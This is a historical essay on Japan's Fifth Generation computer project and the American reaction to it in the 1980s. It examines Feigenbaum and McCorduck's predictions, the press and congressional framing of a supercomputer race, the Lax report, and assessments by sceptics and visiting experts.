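Feigenbaum and McCorduck knew that the project might fall short. They called it a "visionary national gamble" and acknowledged that many Americans were sceptical, although they thought the odds were better than they looked. Their best argument was that even partial success would give Japan a position of "distant leadership" in the world's information business.

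Feigenbaum and McCorduck apparently expected the project to produce enormous spin-offs even if the Japanese never built a fifth generation machine. Schlossstein (1983), a consultant who had worked in Japan for a Wall Street firm, reports this view in *Fifth Generation (Book Review)* and mentions possible uses in computing, telecommunications, industrial robots and defence. Thornburg found opinions divided on whether the project was feasible, but he thought everyone agreed that its interim results would change computing.

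The argument has some force as a bet. Even if an American official in 1983 gave the Japanese project only one chance in ten of taking away the US computer industry, an American programme would have been cheap insurance. It might have cost about a billion dollars over ten years, and the industry was worth far more. It would also have produced useful research if the Japanese threat came to nothing.

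McCarthy expected ICOT to build its parallel logic machines but make little progress on common sense. That would count as partial success, but it would not put Japan in charge of the world's information business, because few customers would want a very fast machine that still could not understand them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's argument required Japan to succeed at something it could sell. Their best reason to expect this was that expert systems already had paying customers, so even a modest improvement might find a market. That supports a forecast of strong Japanese competition in expert systems, but not a forecast that Japan would lead by a wide margin.

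### The predictions

The authors reported many of Japan's published targets, but these were Japan's promises and not their own forecasts. Their own predictions are fewer. Page numbers refer to the 1983 edition, as Garvey cites it, and not to the revised paperback of *The Fifth Generation* (1984). They stated these predictions without conditions:

1. The new technology will give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" over every other country, perhaps by about 1995.
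2. Knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, will dominate computing by the 1990s. This is McCarthy's summary in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*.
3. The project will have enormous spin-offs even if it fails to build its machine, in Schlossstein's summary. They gave no date.
4. Factory workers will fall from 25 per cent of the American workforce to 4 or 5 per cent in less than fifty years, or by the early 2030s. The authors took this from labour economists.
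5. Computers will take over the management of electronic warfare. They gave no date.
6. Machines will take over from people the work of producing the world's new knowledge. They gave no date.
7. In "the near future", nobody will have a plausible claim to be an intellectual without depending closely on computers.

These depended on something else happening first:

8. If the project succeeds even partly, Japan will take a distant lead in the world's information business. They gave no date.
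9. If Japan designs and makes its goods with the new machines, they will be much better than its competitors' goods. The authors said Japan expected to dominate markets for conventional products as a result. They gave no date.
10. If Japan takes the lead in the knowledge industry, it will become "the dominant industrial power in the world" (pp. 1-3). They gave no date.
11. If the United States does not respond, it will become a postindustrial agrarian society (pp. 1-3). They gave no date.
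12. If the armed forces apply intelligent systems to their problems, the weapons of about 1992 will make the smart weapons of 1982 look like wind-up toys.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck dated a Japanese victory only once, to about 1995, and qualified the date with "perhaps". The prediction is also hard to reconcile with their other statements. They wrote in one place that Japan would gain an advantage whether or not the project succeeded, but in another that the advantage depended on at least partial success. A reader could fairly have taken away either version, though the unconditional one is easier to remember.

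The prediction about an agrarian America was probably an exaggeration for effect. It is also almost impossible to test because the United States did respond, so anyone defending it could say that the disaster didn't happen because Americans had listened. The claims about Japan are easier to check.

### What they wanted America to do

Feigenbaum and McCorduck called for an immediate national effort. They wrote that America needed "a national plan of action, a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems (p. 3). They also urged Americans to "mount a large-scale concentrated project of our own", which they called essential to national defence (p. 216). Garvey quotes both passages. Their closing appeal was much less specific. They wrote that the country could choose when to take part but not whether to, and asked only that "whatever plan is chosen" should show the optimism, pragmatism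 and audacity of the American revolutionaries.

Reviewers disagreed about what this meant. McCarthy called Feigenbaum and McCorduck "properly cautious" about what kind of project the country needed. He added that it could not be like Apollo, the programme that put astronauts on the moon. Apollo's planners could see the whole route from the start and cut everything that was not on it, whereas nobody could predict which research would matter for AI. Weizenbaum thought they were recommending a project on the scale of the moon landing. Birss, in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a review in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, also thought they wanted a centrally planned drive as large as the space programme.

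Weizenbaum and Birss were closer to what Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote, since "large-scale", "concentrated" and "national" describe an ambitious project. Weizenbaum named the wrong spacecraft but got the scale about right, because the Space Shuttle, like Apollo, was a huge government engineering programme. McCarthy was right that the closing appeal left the form of the project open, but the argument against copying Apollo was his own. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money, which is nearly the opposite of concentrating it in one large project.

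Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected the Defense Department to be interested in an American fifth generation project. They quoted a Pentagon official who offered to fund one if somebody could think of a good defence application. They insisted that there were other compelling reasons to build one, but Weizenbaum complained that the remaining forty pages did not contain any. His criticism is fair for those pages but not for the whole argument, since Feigenbaum and McCorduck had already written at length about trade and productivity.

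### What the authors said later

Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he had wanted to reach people who might have to fund AI, including senators, representatives, officials, and influential people in New York and in industry, who were already interested in Japan. He recalled deciding to write about Japan's intention to "close the gap with Americans in computation" and about the successes of AI research funded by the Defense Department. Closing a gap is a much smaller achievement than the distant lead the book described.

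By Feigenbaum's count, the book sold about 500,000 copies, including translations and an unauthorised Chinese edition. Jeff Bingaman, a senator from New Mexico, came with his staff to ask whether the United States was falling behind. Feigenbaum said that the book had "a huge influence" on the launch of the Strategic Computing Initiative, the Defense Department's programme in AI and computing, because it won over congressional staff. He said he could not take credit for the whole movement behind MCC, the research consortium that American companies formed in Texas. In *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, his notes on his papers at Stanford, he traces his part in the national debate over research funding to the book and describes the period as one of "high level science politics".

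These are Feigenbaum's recollections of his own influence, and he gave the interview more than twenty years afterwards. In it he discussed the book's purpose, sales and effects in Washington, but did not revisit its predictions. He recalled reading somewhere that it is all right to be wrong as long as you are not boring, and credited McCorduck with making sure that they were not boring.

McCorduck writes in her memoir that the publisher's editor cut so much of what she considered lively that she and Feigenbaum at one point withdrew the book and offered to return their advance. One of the passages he removed described a "geriatric robot" that would bathe old people, feed them and listen to the same stories again and again. She put it back, against Feigenbaum's advice. Weizenbaum treated it as a serious proposal and was appalled. McCorduck says she meant it as a joke, although she later thought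 such robots would be useful. She misremembers part of Weizenbaum's review, writing that it opened by comparing her and Feigenbaum to Mussolini, Hitler and Pinochet. The names he used were Goebbels, Marx, Pinochet and Stalin.

She also says the project did not turn out quite as the Japanese had hoped. She lists explanations that others have given: it came too early, ordinary computer parts improved so fast that special machines lost their purpose, or the programming language was too cumbersome. For the technical results she relies on the evaluation by Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*. She concludes that the lack of ways to handle very large stores of knowledge had been a bigger problem for AI than the lack of parallel computers. Feigenbaum's experience with DENDRAL might have led the authors to expect this in 1983.

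## How did the press and Congress present the threat?

Newspapers, magazines and members of Congress mostly presented the threat as a race to build the best supercomputer. The word normally means the fastest machines for scientific calculation, but many writers also used it for the reasoning machines that ICOT hoped to build. In 1983 Japanese companies had fast scientific computers almost ready to deliver, while Japan's AI effort consisted of a plan and a young laboratory. Because both kinds of machine were called supercomputers, people could easily take progress in scientific computing as a sign that thinking machines were on the way.

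### Press coverage

In April 1983 the New York Daily News ran a two-part series by its science editor, Edward Edelson. *Blast from the past*, a blog post by rbielak, reproduces the second part, "Japanese Computer Challenge". Edelson wrote that the Fifth Generation project aimed to make "supercomputers that can see, listen, talk and think", and that American visitors to the Tokyo conference had started a debate by reporting on it at home. Feigenbaum and Richard Dolen of the Office of Naval Research saw the project as the most urgent challenge yet to American dominance in computing. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the Japanese goals were unrealistic and expected AI to arrive "over the next couple of centuries".

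Edelson counted two or three expert systems in actual use, and the ones he named were all American. PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease at a California hospital, copied the methods of a single doctor who was unusually good at explaining his decisions. Builders of such systems estimated that each usable rule took about an hour of interviewing. At that rate, ten people could produce the 20,000 rules in the Japanese plan in about a year, a small effort for a national project. But Edelson added that experts rarely knew all their own assumptions, so somebody had to keep correcting the rules afterwards.

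The article ended by reporting that Schwartz and Feigenbaum did agree that, unless Americans organised their research, the dominant supercomputers and "thinking programs" of the future would probably be Japanese. Schwartz had just served on a government panel that feared Japan would take the lead in supercomputers, so his worry about those was consistent with his other views. But Edelson's sentence also attributed to him a worry about thinking programs, which is odd if he thought they were centuries away.

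*Newsweek* put the subject on its cover on 4 July 1983. In The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum called the story much shorter and better than Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, though he objected to the article's enthusiasm for weapons. The passage he quoted describes what American forces might do with AI and faster computers, such as send out drone aircraft and unmanned submarines or give commanders a machine to advise them in battle. These systems did not exist yet and were not Japanese. An official who ran computing research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told the magazine that such work was "a very sexy area to the military". His agency also funded much of American AI research, so he was not a neutral judge of its promise.

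BusinessWeek's *The Battle of the Supercomputers* (17 October 1983) had firmer evidence because it dealt with products. Hitachi and Fujitsu were going to deliver supercomputers by 1984 that were designed to be faster than American machines. Their plan to lead the industry by 1990 was only an ambition.

In November 1983 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, published an article by Robert Kahn of DARPA on the new generation of computers. Miller (1985) lists the article in *Fifth Generation Supercomputers* and quotes Kahn's example of parallel processing. A computer that splits an hour of recorded speech into 100 pieces of 36 seconds, and gives each piece to its own processor, could process the recording up to a hundred times faster because the pieces hardly depend on one another. A chain of reasoning is harder to divide, since each step may need the result of the one before.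 Kahn's example illustrated what parallel machines could do in principle and did not describe anything Japan had built.

British papers covered the story early. Miller's bibliography includes a *Financial Times* article of 16 December 1982, "Super Breed Seen as Key to Leadership", and a piece by the journalist Rex Malik in the trade weekly *Computing* on 3 March 1983, "In the Maze of the Fifth Generation". Malcolm Peltu wrote about "the dangers of Fifth-Generation ballyhoo" in the journal *Behaviour and Information Technology* the same year. In November 1984 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain and Japan were at odds over computer research.

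Malik had also published a table of Japan's ten-year targets in the American paper *Computerworld Extra* in November 1982. Two months later, the table appeared among the charts attached to a memo for US intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983). One target was to partly automate the collection of expert knowledge, so Edelson was wrong to write that the Japanese programme did not include this.

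The following summer, Davidson (1984), in *The rising sun approaches high noon*, told readers of *Creative Computing* that Japan's exports of computers, peripherals and components to the United States had passed $1.5 billion in 1983. Japanese companies had made 2.6 million floppy disk drives that year, ten times as many as in 1981. They also led the markets for memory chips, fax machines and dot matrix printers. Davidson's only news from ICOT was that a desk-sized computer for developing software was due in early 1985. He thought Japan was closing the gap in software too, but almost all the market positions he listed were in hardware.

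Reports of the project's cost varied widely. Davidson put it at $450 million, while Miller cited an estimate of $1.35 billion, two thirds of it from industry. In October 1989, the Los Angeles Times article *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* described a "multibillion-dollar effort" comparable to the American moon landing. The project actually received 54.15 billion yen, less than $500 million at any exchange rate of the decade, though the companies may have spent additional money of their own.

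### The Lax report

The most authoritative warning about supercomputers came from a panel of 15 scientists and engineers chaired by Peter Lax, a mathematician at New York University. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the panel, which held a workshop with over a hundred participants in June 1982 and presented its conclusions that December in *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982). *Retrospective on the Lax Report* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025) still describes the report as a landmark of American policy on high-performance computing.

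The panel worried mainly about science. American researchers used supercomputers to design aircraft wings, model the weather and simulate nuclear weapons, but few universities had one. No American campus had ever installed the Control Data 7600, the leading machine of the early 1970s, although several foreign universities had. The panel also thought existing machines were far too slow. Designing a whole aircraft by computer, for instance, would require a machine about 100 times more powerful.

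The panel cited Japanese competition as a reason to act quickly. It wrote that American dominance of the supercomputer market "may soon be a thing of the past" and thought the United States was unlikely to lead in the next generation of machines. Hitachi and Fujitsu had announced computers that looked comparable to the best American ones, the Cray-1 and Control Data's Cyber 205. The Japanese government was funding the Superspeed project, and the United States had no equivalent. When NASA asked for a very fast machine to simulate air flow, the two American suppliers had offered versions of their existing machines, and neither could promise the performance NASA wanted.

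This was reasonable evidence of a coming contest in scientific computing. But the panel exaggerated the Superspeed project's goal when it wrote that Japan was aiming for a machine "one thousand times faster than current machines" by 1989. In an appendix to the same report, Lawrence Lee of the National Science Foundation gave the target as 10 billion arithmetic operations per second (10 gigaflops). By his figures, the machine would be about 114 times as fast as the Cray-1, which ran at 88 million, and 25 times as fast as the Cyber 205, which ran at 400 million. Lee also described the goal as a thousandfold gain, so the panel probably took the mistake from him. By May 1984, *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops*, in the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, put the gain at about 20 times.

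The panel's spending comparison was also misleading. The panel estimated that the United States invested $25 million to $50 million a year in supercomputer research and development, and contrasted this with Japan's $200 million project. But the Japanese figure covered about eight years, or roughly $25 million a year. Japanese companies also had their own supercomputer projects, so Japan's total was higher than that, but the panel's figures do not show that Japan was spending more than the United States.

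### The hearings in Congress

Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science and Technology heard from researchers and laboratory directors on 14 and 15 June 1983. According to the summary of the committee's *Computers and their role in energy research* (1983), witnesses discussed whether federal involvement would help or hinder computer development. Some argued that companies needed to share basic research for the United States to stay competitive with Japan.

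The full House Committee on Science and Technology held its own hearings on 15 and 16 November and published the record as *Supercomputers* (1984). The Physics Today article *Supercomputers* (May 1984) reports that the chairman, Don Fuqua of Florida, opened by expressing "the desire to be number 1". He told the committee that "Japan is threatening our entire computer industry."

That was a much larger claim than the Lax panel's. Miller put supercomputers at only about 1 per cent of the computer business, and manufacturers considered two thirds of the models ever built to be commercial failures. Most large American computer companies stayed out of the market. Japan could have taken all of it without much direct harm to IBM.

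The argument for a wider threat depended on spin-offs. Companies that built the fastest machines would learn to make better chips and ordinary computers, and industries that used them would design better products. Oil, car and aircraft companies were already starting to do so. This was plausible as a long-term concern. Physics Today explained that people worried less about Japan taking control of large-scale computing in the next few years than about what would come later. Fuqua's statement left out that qualification.

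Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, made the most alarming comparison. Physics Today reports that, a few weeks before the November hearings, he described the threat in *Newsweek* as another Pearl Harbor waiting to happen. The comparison was a poor description of Japan's behaviour, because the attack on Pearl Harbor worked through secrecy and Japan had publicised the Fifth Generation project from the start. Dertouzos may only have meant that Americans were complacent. But the name also reminded American readers of Japan as a wartime enemy, which made a commercial contest sound like an attack.

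Jack Worlton of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, predicted that without more federal support the American supercomputer industry would be "overwhelmed by the Japanese and possibly Europeans in the long term". He had co-written *Japanese supercomputer technology* (1982) with Buzbee and Ewald for *Science*, and charts from Los Alamos accompanied the intelligence memo. People at the laboratory knew supercomputers better than almost anyone, but they also had good reason to welcome government support for the manufacturers, because they had nine of the machines and wanted faster ones.

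A group of officials from several federal agencies reached similar conclusions in *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983), a report from FCCSET, the council that coordinated federal science policy. The group thought "business as usual" had little chance against Japan's alliance of government and industry. American supercomputers had been getting four or five times faster every four or five years, and Japan was aiming for a hundredfold gain by 1990. The group wanted the government to set a goal of 200 times the power of current machines and to promise to buy at least three of each American model that reached it.

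Its best evidence concerned the supply of chips. Cray Research and Control Data did not make their own, and American chip makers had little interest in such a small market. The supercomputer companies were therefore already buying some memory chips from Japan, whose supercomputer makers competed with them. Buying processing chips there would be even riskier, because the supplier would have to see the computer's internal design.

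The group's comparison of resources was less convincing. It noted that the six Japanese companies in the Superspeed project had about eight times the revenue of the American supercomputer makers, and estimated that the project had at least ten times the resources behind it. But the Japanese companies also sold many other products, so their total revenue shows only how much they could have spent on supercomputers.

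The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took a broader view in *Industry-to-Industry International Armaments Cooperation* (1984). Its task force, made up almost entirely of executives from American defence companies, judged Japanese technology "equal to ours in many fields" and superior in some. The executives also admitted that Americans knew relatively little about Japanese research, while the Japanese knew a great deal about American research, and asked for faster translation of Japanese papers. They had met leading Japanese companies and probably knew their products well, but their admission suggests that they were less able to judge work still in the laboratory, which included all of Japan's new AI.

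### Eighty-five of eighty-seven machines

Physics Today also reported that American companies had made 85 of the 87 most powerful computers then running in the non-communist world, which put the warnings in perspective. The other two were presumably the supercomputers that Fujitsu and Hitachi had recently delivered to the universities of Nagoya and Tokyo. An earlier inventory in the CIA's files lists 61 supercomputers installed or on order, all of them American, including two for Japan.

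So the United States was well ahead in 1983, but a count of installed machines mostly reflects past purchases and would be slow to show a new competitor. The machines coming onto the market were much more evenly matched. Davidson gives advertised speeds of 500 million operations per second for Fujitsu's new model and 630 million for Hitachi's, and says NEC promised 1.3 billion. FCCSET expected the next American machine, the Cray-2, to reach 800 million. These were all peak speeds, which computers seldom sustain on real work. Physics Today concluded that the Japanese machines were fast, "but not out of the US ballpark".

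President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, rejected the dire predictions in testimony to Congress. He said the government was committed to keeping America's "historic lead" in general-purpose computers, but would not start a crash programme or another Manhattan Project. He argued that companies should choose their own technologies and markets, and pointed out that they were already spending more on supercomputer research and had begun to pool some of it in consortia such as MCC.

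Keyworth's answer was closer to the evidence than Fuqua's statement, but it also suited an administration that disliked intervening in industry. His disagreement with the Lax panel was smaller than it sounds, since he accepted that the government should keep buying supercomputers, support research and give universities better access to the machines. He also worried about the supply of specialists. American universities had awarded only 225 doctorates in computer science and engineering the previous year, and he wanted "to do something quickly" about it. He mainly objected to the idea that Japan was about to win and that only a huge government project could stop it.

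Officials had disagreed about this from the beginning. A White House committee on supercomputers met on 24 January 1983, ten months before Fuqua's hearings. According to an Intelligence Community Staff memo, opinions "differed dramatically", the committee reached no consensus, and there appeared to be no strong commitment to a concentrated response.

### Two projects under one name

The same memo shows how easily people ran the Japanese projects together. Its charts list the Superspeed and Fifth Generation projects separately, yet the memo asked agencies whether Washington should help to develop "the fifth generation supercomputer". No such machine was planned in Japan. The projects differed in almost every technical respect:

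| | Fifth Generation project | Superspeed project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reasoning with stored knowledge | Scientific calculation |
| Started | April 1982 | January 1982 |
| Due to finish | After about ten years | 1989 |
| Run by | ICOT | The Electrotechnical Laboratory, with six companies |
| Speed target | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 10 billion floating-point operations per second |

A computer's speed at one of these tasks is weak evidence of its speed at the other. The supercomputers of the time were fastest when they did the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers, as in a weather forecast. A logic program jumps from one rule to another depending on its last result, so hardware designed for long lists of numbers helps it much less. Fujitsu's new supercomputer was therefore good evidence that Japan could compete with Cray, but not that Japan could build a reasoning machine.

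Physics Today made the confusion worse. It described Feigenbaum as warning that the United States lacked the resolve to beat Japan to "a new breed of supercomputers", and wrote that the Lax panel endorsed his assessment. The panel had warned about machines for scientific calculation. It had not endorsed Feigenbaum's AI forecast, which one of its members, Schwartz, had publicly rejected.

Miller combined the projects on purpose, calling his paper "a deliberate mixing of two technologies". He wrote it in April 1985 for the Senior Seminar, a US government course for senior officials. He acknowledged that the Japanese kept the two apart, but argued that faster computers would greatly speed up progress in AI. That may have been true in the long run, but Japan's position in supercomputers was still not a measure of its position in AI.

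The mistake was understandable because MITI funded both projects, the same six companies took part in both, and both relied on parallel processing. Earlier plans for the Fifth Generation project may also have contributed. Lee wrote that the project "in its final approved form" contained little if any work on faster components, which suggests that earlier versions had contained more. A chart in the intelligence memo, based on a May 1982 article in *Byte* magazine, lists a processor for up to 100 billion floating-point operations per second as part of the project, which may be left over from an earlier plan. Still, FCCSET got the distinction right in 1983, when it stated that Fifth Generation computers were not supercomputers in the usual sense and left them out of its study.

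*Physics Today* made the clearest error when it wrote that the Fifth Generation project would use three chip technologies: Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work only at extremely low temperatures; gallium arsenide, a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon; and high-electron-mobility transistors, built in layers so that electrons meet fewer obstacles. All three belonged to the Superspeed project, as Lee, Davidson and *Electronic Design* agree. FCCSET lists them under a third MITI project, on new components, but says they were meant for the supercomputer project.

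ICOT could use such chips if they became available, but its planners had chosen not to depend on them. They were betting instead on new ways of organising processors and on logic programming, where Japanese companies' excellent record in electronics was much less relevant. A reader of Physics Today would have thought that Japan's plan for AI depended on a revolution in electronics.

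## What did sceptics and visiting experts say at the time?

Most critics of the Fifth Generation project expected ICOT to build fast machines that would not be very intelligent. Experts who visited Japan found good hardware, weaker software and no breakthrough in AI. But hardly any of them told Western governments to ignore the project, and some used it to argue for new programmes at home.

### Doubts about machine intelligence

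McCarthy made the clearest forecast in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, which he had drafted by November 1983 and which appeared in the magazine *Reason* in April 1984. He expected the parallel machines to work but saw no grounds for optimism about common sense within ten years, which turned out to be a good forecast. He found nobody at ICOT working on common sense and noted that Japanese researchers had contributed little to the subject.

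McCarthy also complained that the planners had not defined how intelligent the machines should be or what people would use them for. This was only partly fair, because JIPDEC had published checkable targets for the vocabulary size and accuracy of translation. But the planners had no such measure for common sense, so nobody could have told from their targets whether ICOT was getting closer to it.

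Japanese experts reached much the same view as McCarthy, who might have overrated the importance of common sense because it was his own field. In January 1983, nine months after ICOT opened, the Japanese government asked an advisory council to report on AI. The council submitted its proposal in March 1985, and Japanese newspapers called it the sixth generation. According to Gaines's summary in *Sixth Generation Computing*, the council's experts wrote that expert systems had captured specialised knowledge but not general knowledge, and that researchers still had to find a way to formalise common sense. They wanted to begin with the physiology of the brain, psychology, linguistics and logic.

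Gaines wrote in 1986 that ICOT was concentrating on machines that ran Prolog quickly and searched databases. He thought it was doing "no direct research on artificial intelligence" or on how people would communicate with the machines. Anyone who counts logic programming as AI would dispute his wording. He also relied on a 1984 progress report, and ICOT's schedule put the machines first and most of the applications later. So he had good evidence of ICOT's early priorities, but not of what it would eventually achieve. He passed on a report that MITI had agreed to fund at least part of the new proposal with $32 million over ten years, about 7 per cent of what the government planned to spend on the Fifth Generation project.

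Gaines quotes a 1984 interview in which Fuchi, ICOT's director, was asked whether research on human thinking might guide the design of the new machines. Fuchi replied that logic was the only solution available so far and that the field needed more research. "What, really, is going on in our brain?" he asked, and called it a rather difficult problem.

Weizenbaum, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983, expected remarkable Japanese hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". He didn't argue for this forecast in detail, but he pointed out that both the parallel designs and the programming language came from Western researchers, which made a large technical surprise less likely.

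Weizenbaum gave more attention to the history of such promises. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had written that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected these machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind within the "visible future". Weizenbaum argued that if words like "understanding" meant what Simon and Newell had apparently meant, the Japanese had little left to do, but if the words had their usual meanings, the prospects for anything like full success were very dim.

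A quarter-century of missed forecasts is a good reason to discount the next one, but it can't show that a particular project will fail, because computers had become vastly faster since 1958 and a few expert systems now did useful work. McCarthy thought publicity about AI came round roughly every seven years, when editors all wanted a story and then suddenly tired of the subject. But he judged that this round had more facts behind it than earlier ones, thanks to expert systems.

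Most of Weizenbaum's review was about whether anyone should want such machines. He was alarmed that Moto-oka, who had chaired the planning committee, expected fifth generation computers to eliminate "distortions in values". Weizenbaum wrote that totalitarian governments already did that by unpleasant methods, and that Moto-oka was promising to do it without anyone noticing.

Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum continued the argument in the issue of 8 December. In a joking open letter, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum the Torquemada of computing, after the Spanish inquisitor, and said they had stopped work on the geriatric robot to build him an expert system that could recognise a joke. They also suggested replacing the computer with "reading and writing" in the passages he had quoted, since writing had made much of the world's wickedness possible too. This reasonably answered his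 moral complaint, but they did not address his forecast about Japanese hardware or the comparison with 1958.

Weizenbaum answered that they had also ignored his questions about their scholarship. They had written that the mathematician John von Neumann's last published work was a long argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum knew of no such work and asked where to find it. He also wrote that people could and would build even the robot his opponents had meant as a joke, and that this prospect depressed him. He was therefore less sceptical about technology in general than his review might suggest, since a robot can keep an old person company without understanding what it hears.

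McCarthy objected to the tone of the debate, complaining that people wrote as though only one country's computer industry could survive. "It isn't a struggle to the death," he wrote in his notes for the *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, adding that journalists thought the best way to hold a reader's attention was to threaten him with death.

But McCarthy also thought the hope of quick applications had drawn too many students away from basic research in the United States and Britain. He joked that if Americans matched ICOT's 40 engineers with a team that reflected the output of their own universities, they would send 20 engineers and 20 lawyers. He feared that a single government plan would reward whichever group was best at politics, and pointed out that the integrated circuits of the 1980s came from an approach the government had declined to support in 1960.

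### The Japanese writing system

J. Marshall Unger, a linguist at the University of Hawaii, argued in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) that Japan was betting on AI partly because its writing system was so hard to use on computers, a problem most American critics had overlooked. Written Japanese combines phonetic signs with thousands of Chinese-derived characters (kanji). A keyboard cannot have a key for each kanji, so people usually type the sound of a word and let the computer find the characters.

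Many Japanese words sound alike, which makes this difficult. *Kikai*, for example, can mean "machine" or "opportunity", which are written with different kanji. A person can easily tell from the context which is meant, but for a computer this is another case of the common-sense problem.

According to *The Price of Tradition*, a chapter of Unger's book, tasks that would be cheap if computers stored Japanese by its sounds became difficult and expensive with kanji. Entering text was a worse problem than printing it. Unger thought Japan was willing to pay almost anything for the "dubious privilege" of using kanji on computers, even in everyday work that didn't need them. *FifthGen*, a short commentary on a personal website, reports that Unger saw the project as a vain hope of escaping this handicap through computers. A newspaper review that Unger quotes described the fallacy as expecting machines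 that people could use without any training.

Unger's theory explains why the Japanese planners cared so much about machines that could take dictation and read handwriting. MITI's earlier project on pattern recognition had also concentrated on kanji. But the theory doesn't explain the whole project. JIPDEC gave many other reasons for it, including low productivity and an ageing population, and the writing system has no obvious connection with parallel processing or logic programming. Ordinary software was also beginning to help, since in 1985 the council's experts listed converting phonetic signs into kanji among the main areas of existing work on language.

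Japan's success is also hard to explain if kanji are a severe handicap. In an invited review of Unger's book, published in *Reviews (I)* (1988), William Hannas asked how one of the world's most literate and prosperous societies could have become so with such a writing system. Japan may have prospered despite kanji, since a rich country can tolerate an inefficient practice. But in that case the handicap was probably not severe enough to decide who would lead in AI.

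### What a Canadian team saw in 1984

Four computer scientists from the University of Waterloo in Ontario spent two weeks in Japan in October and November 1984 with two former colleagues and financial support from the Canadian government. *Fifth Generation Computing* (Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, 1984) describes their visits to laboratories at Mitsubishi Electric, Oki Electric and Fujitsu, an Oki printer factory, and the project's second international conference in Tokyo. The visitors knew the technology well enough to question the engineers about their designs, and they usually said which of their own judgements were guesses.

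They found that ICOT had met its first-phase objectives on schedule, apart from minor changes, but that these objectives were modest because ICOT only had to build prototypes and tools. They wrote that "no single result from Japan to date is technologically breathtaking." They considered much of the work catch-up and some of it misguided or naive.

The main product of the first phase was a workstation for running Prolog, which Mitsubishi built to ICOT's high-level design. Mitsubishi's laboratory had opened only in 1981 and already employed about 300 professionals. The team judged their expertise to be of world standard but saw "nothing earthshakingly original". It expected Mitsubishi to have delivered 26 workstations to ICOT by January 1985.

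Oki had built a very similar workstation in a laboratory that the visitors considered poorly equipped. Its engineers had measured the machine at 10,000 LIPS and hoped to reach 20,000 to 30,000. ICOT's first target had been 30,000 by December 1983. Oki's result shows that the technology still needed considerable improvement, though not that ICOT missed its target, because Oki's machine was not the official one. JIPDEC estimated that ordinary computers had already run at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS when the project began.

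Some of the Canadians thought both companies' workstations had a design error. They believed Oki's engineers had followed ICOT's specification without thinking hard about the machine's purpose, and they suspected that nobody at ICOT was completely sure the specification was right.

### Too few processors at work

The most important technical evidence came from a paper at the Tokyo conference, which tested three ways of dividing a logic program among several processors:

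- OR-parallelism tries alternative rules at the same time.
- AND-parallelism checks the conditions of a single rule at the same time. If a rule lets Mrs Sato have a drug only when she has an infection and is not allergic to it, one processor can check each condition.
- Unification parallelism divides the work of matching a question to the facts and rules that might answer it.

The experiments kept at most four to six processors busy and made the programs run only two to four times faster than on one. Aleliunas and colleagues called this "hardly encouraging", because a large machine would need to use hundreds of processors. One likely reason is that many rules have only a few conditions, and many questions have only a few rules that might answer them, so the program soon runs out of separate tasks for more processors to do.

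To reach even the lower end of its final target, 100 million LIPS, ICOT would need about 3,300 processors running at 30,000 LIPS each, all fully occupied. JIPDEC's most ambitious design had 1,000 to 10,000 processors, so the target was possible in theory. But a fourfold gain over a single processor would give only 120,000 LIPS, less than 1/800 of the target. Better chips would make each processor faster over the decade, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

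The Canadians cautioned that the data were very preliminary and that the programmers might have carelessly written their Prolog in ways that left little for a second processor to do. They also doubted that the project needed a huge parallel machine. Desktop computers were already replacing mainframes for ordinary work, and if the same happened with reasoning machines, the small workstation could succeed even if parallel processing disappointed. That was a fair point about the market, but a small workstation would not have given ICOT the speed that its planners considered essential to practical AI.

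Many observers at the conference expected the second phase to be much harder than the first and to give a better indication of what the project would achieve. Oki was already designing a large parallel machine for that phase, based on dataflow principles, and hoped to have it running in April 1985. Some visitors called the design bold and courageous, while another called it foolhardy.

### Weak software

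The most consistent finding in visitors' reports was that Japan was stronger in hardware than in software. One of the Canadians, Eric Manning, had co-written a report on an earlier trip in 1983, which found that Japanese expertise lessened as the subject became more abstract. According to the report, Japanese engineers were superb at packaging, mechanical design and manufacturing, but in computer architecture and software they at best imitated good Western work and at worst produced designs that were "just plain terrible". The 1984 visitors agreed, except about a few of Mitsubishi's software designers, who knew the Western work thoroughly, criticised it intelligently and clearly enjoyed inventing things. Because of these designers, the team thought competitive Japanese software might soon appear.

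Engineers at Oki were planning to simulate electronic circuits with a program written in Prolog. One of the visitors, who had long studied such simulators, compared this to cracking walnuts with a sledgehammer and expected the program to run appallingly slowly. The visiting team guessed that ICOT had wanted every company to show some use of the new tools and that Oki could not think of a better one.

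Japan also had a poor record in joint software projects. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) described how MITI organised the Japan Software Company in 1966 with Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and a bank. The company had 200 engineers and a subsidy of 2 billion yen to create a common programming language for the manufacturers' incompatible computers. Hitachi and Fujitsu then decided to make their computers compatible with IBM's, while NEC kept its own design. The common language failed completely, and MITI dissolved the company in 1972.

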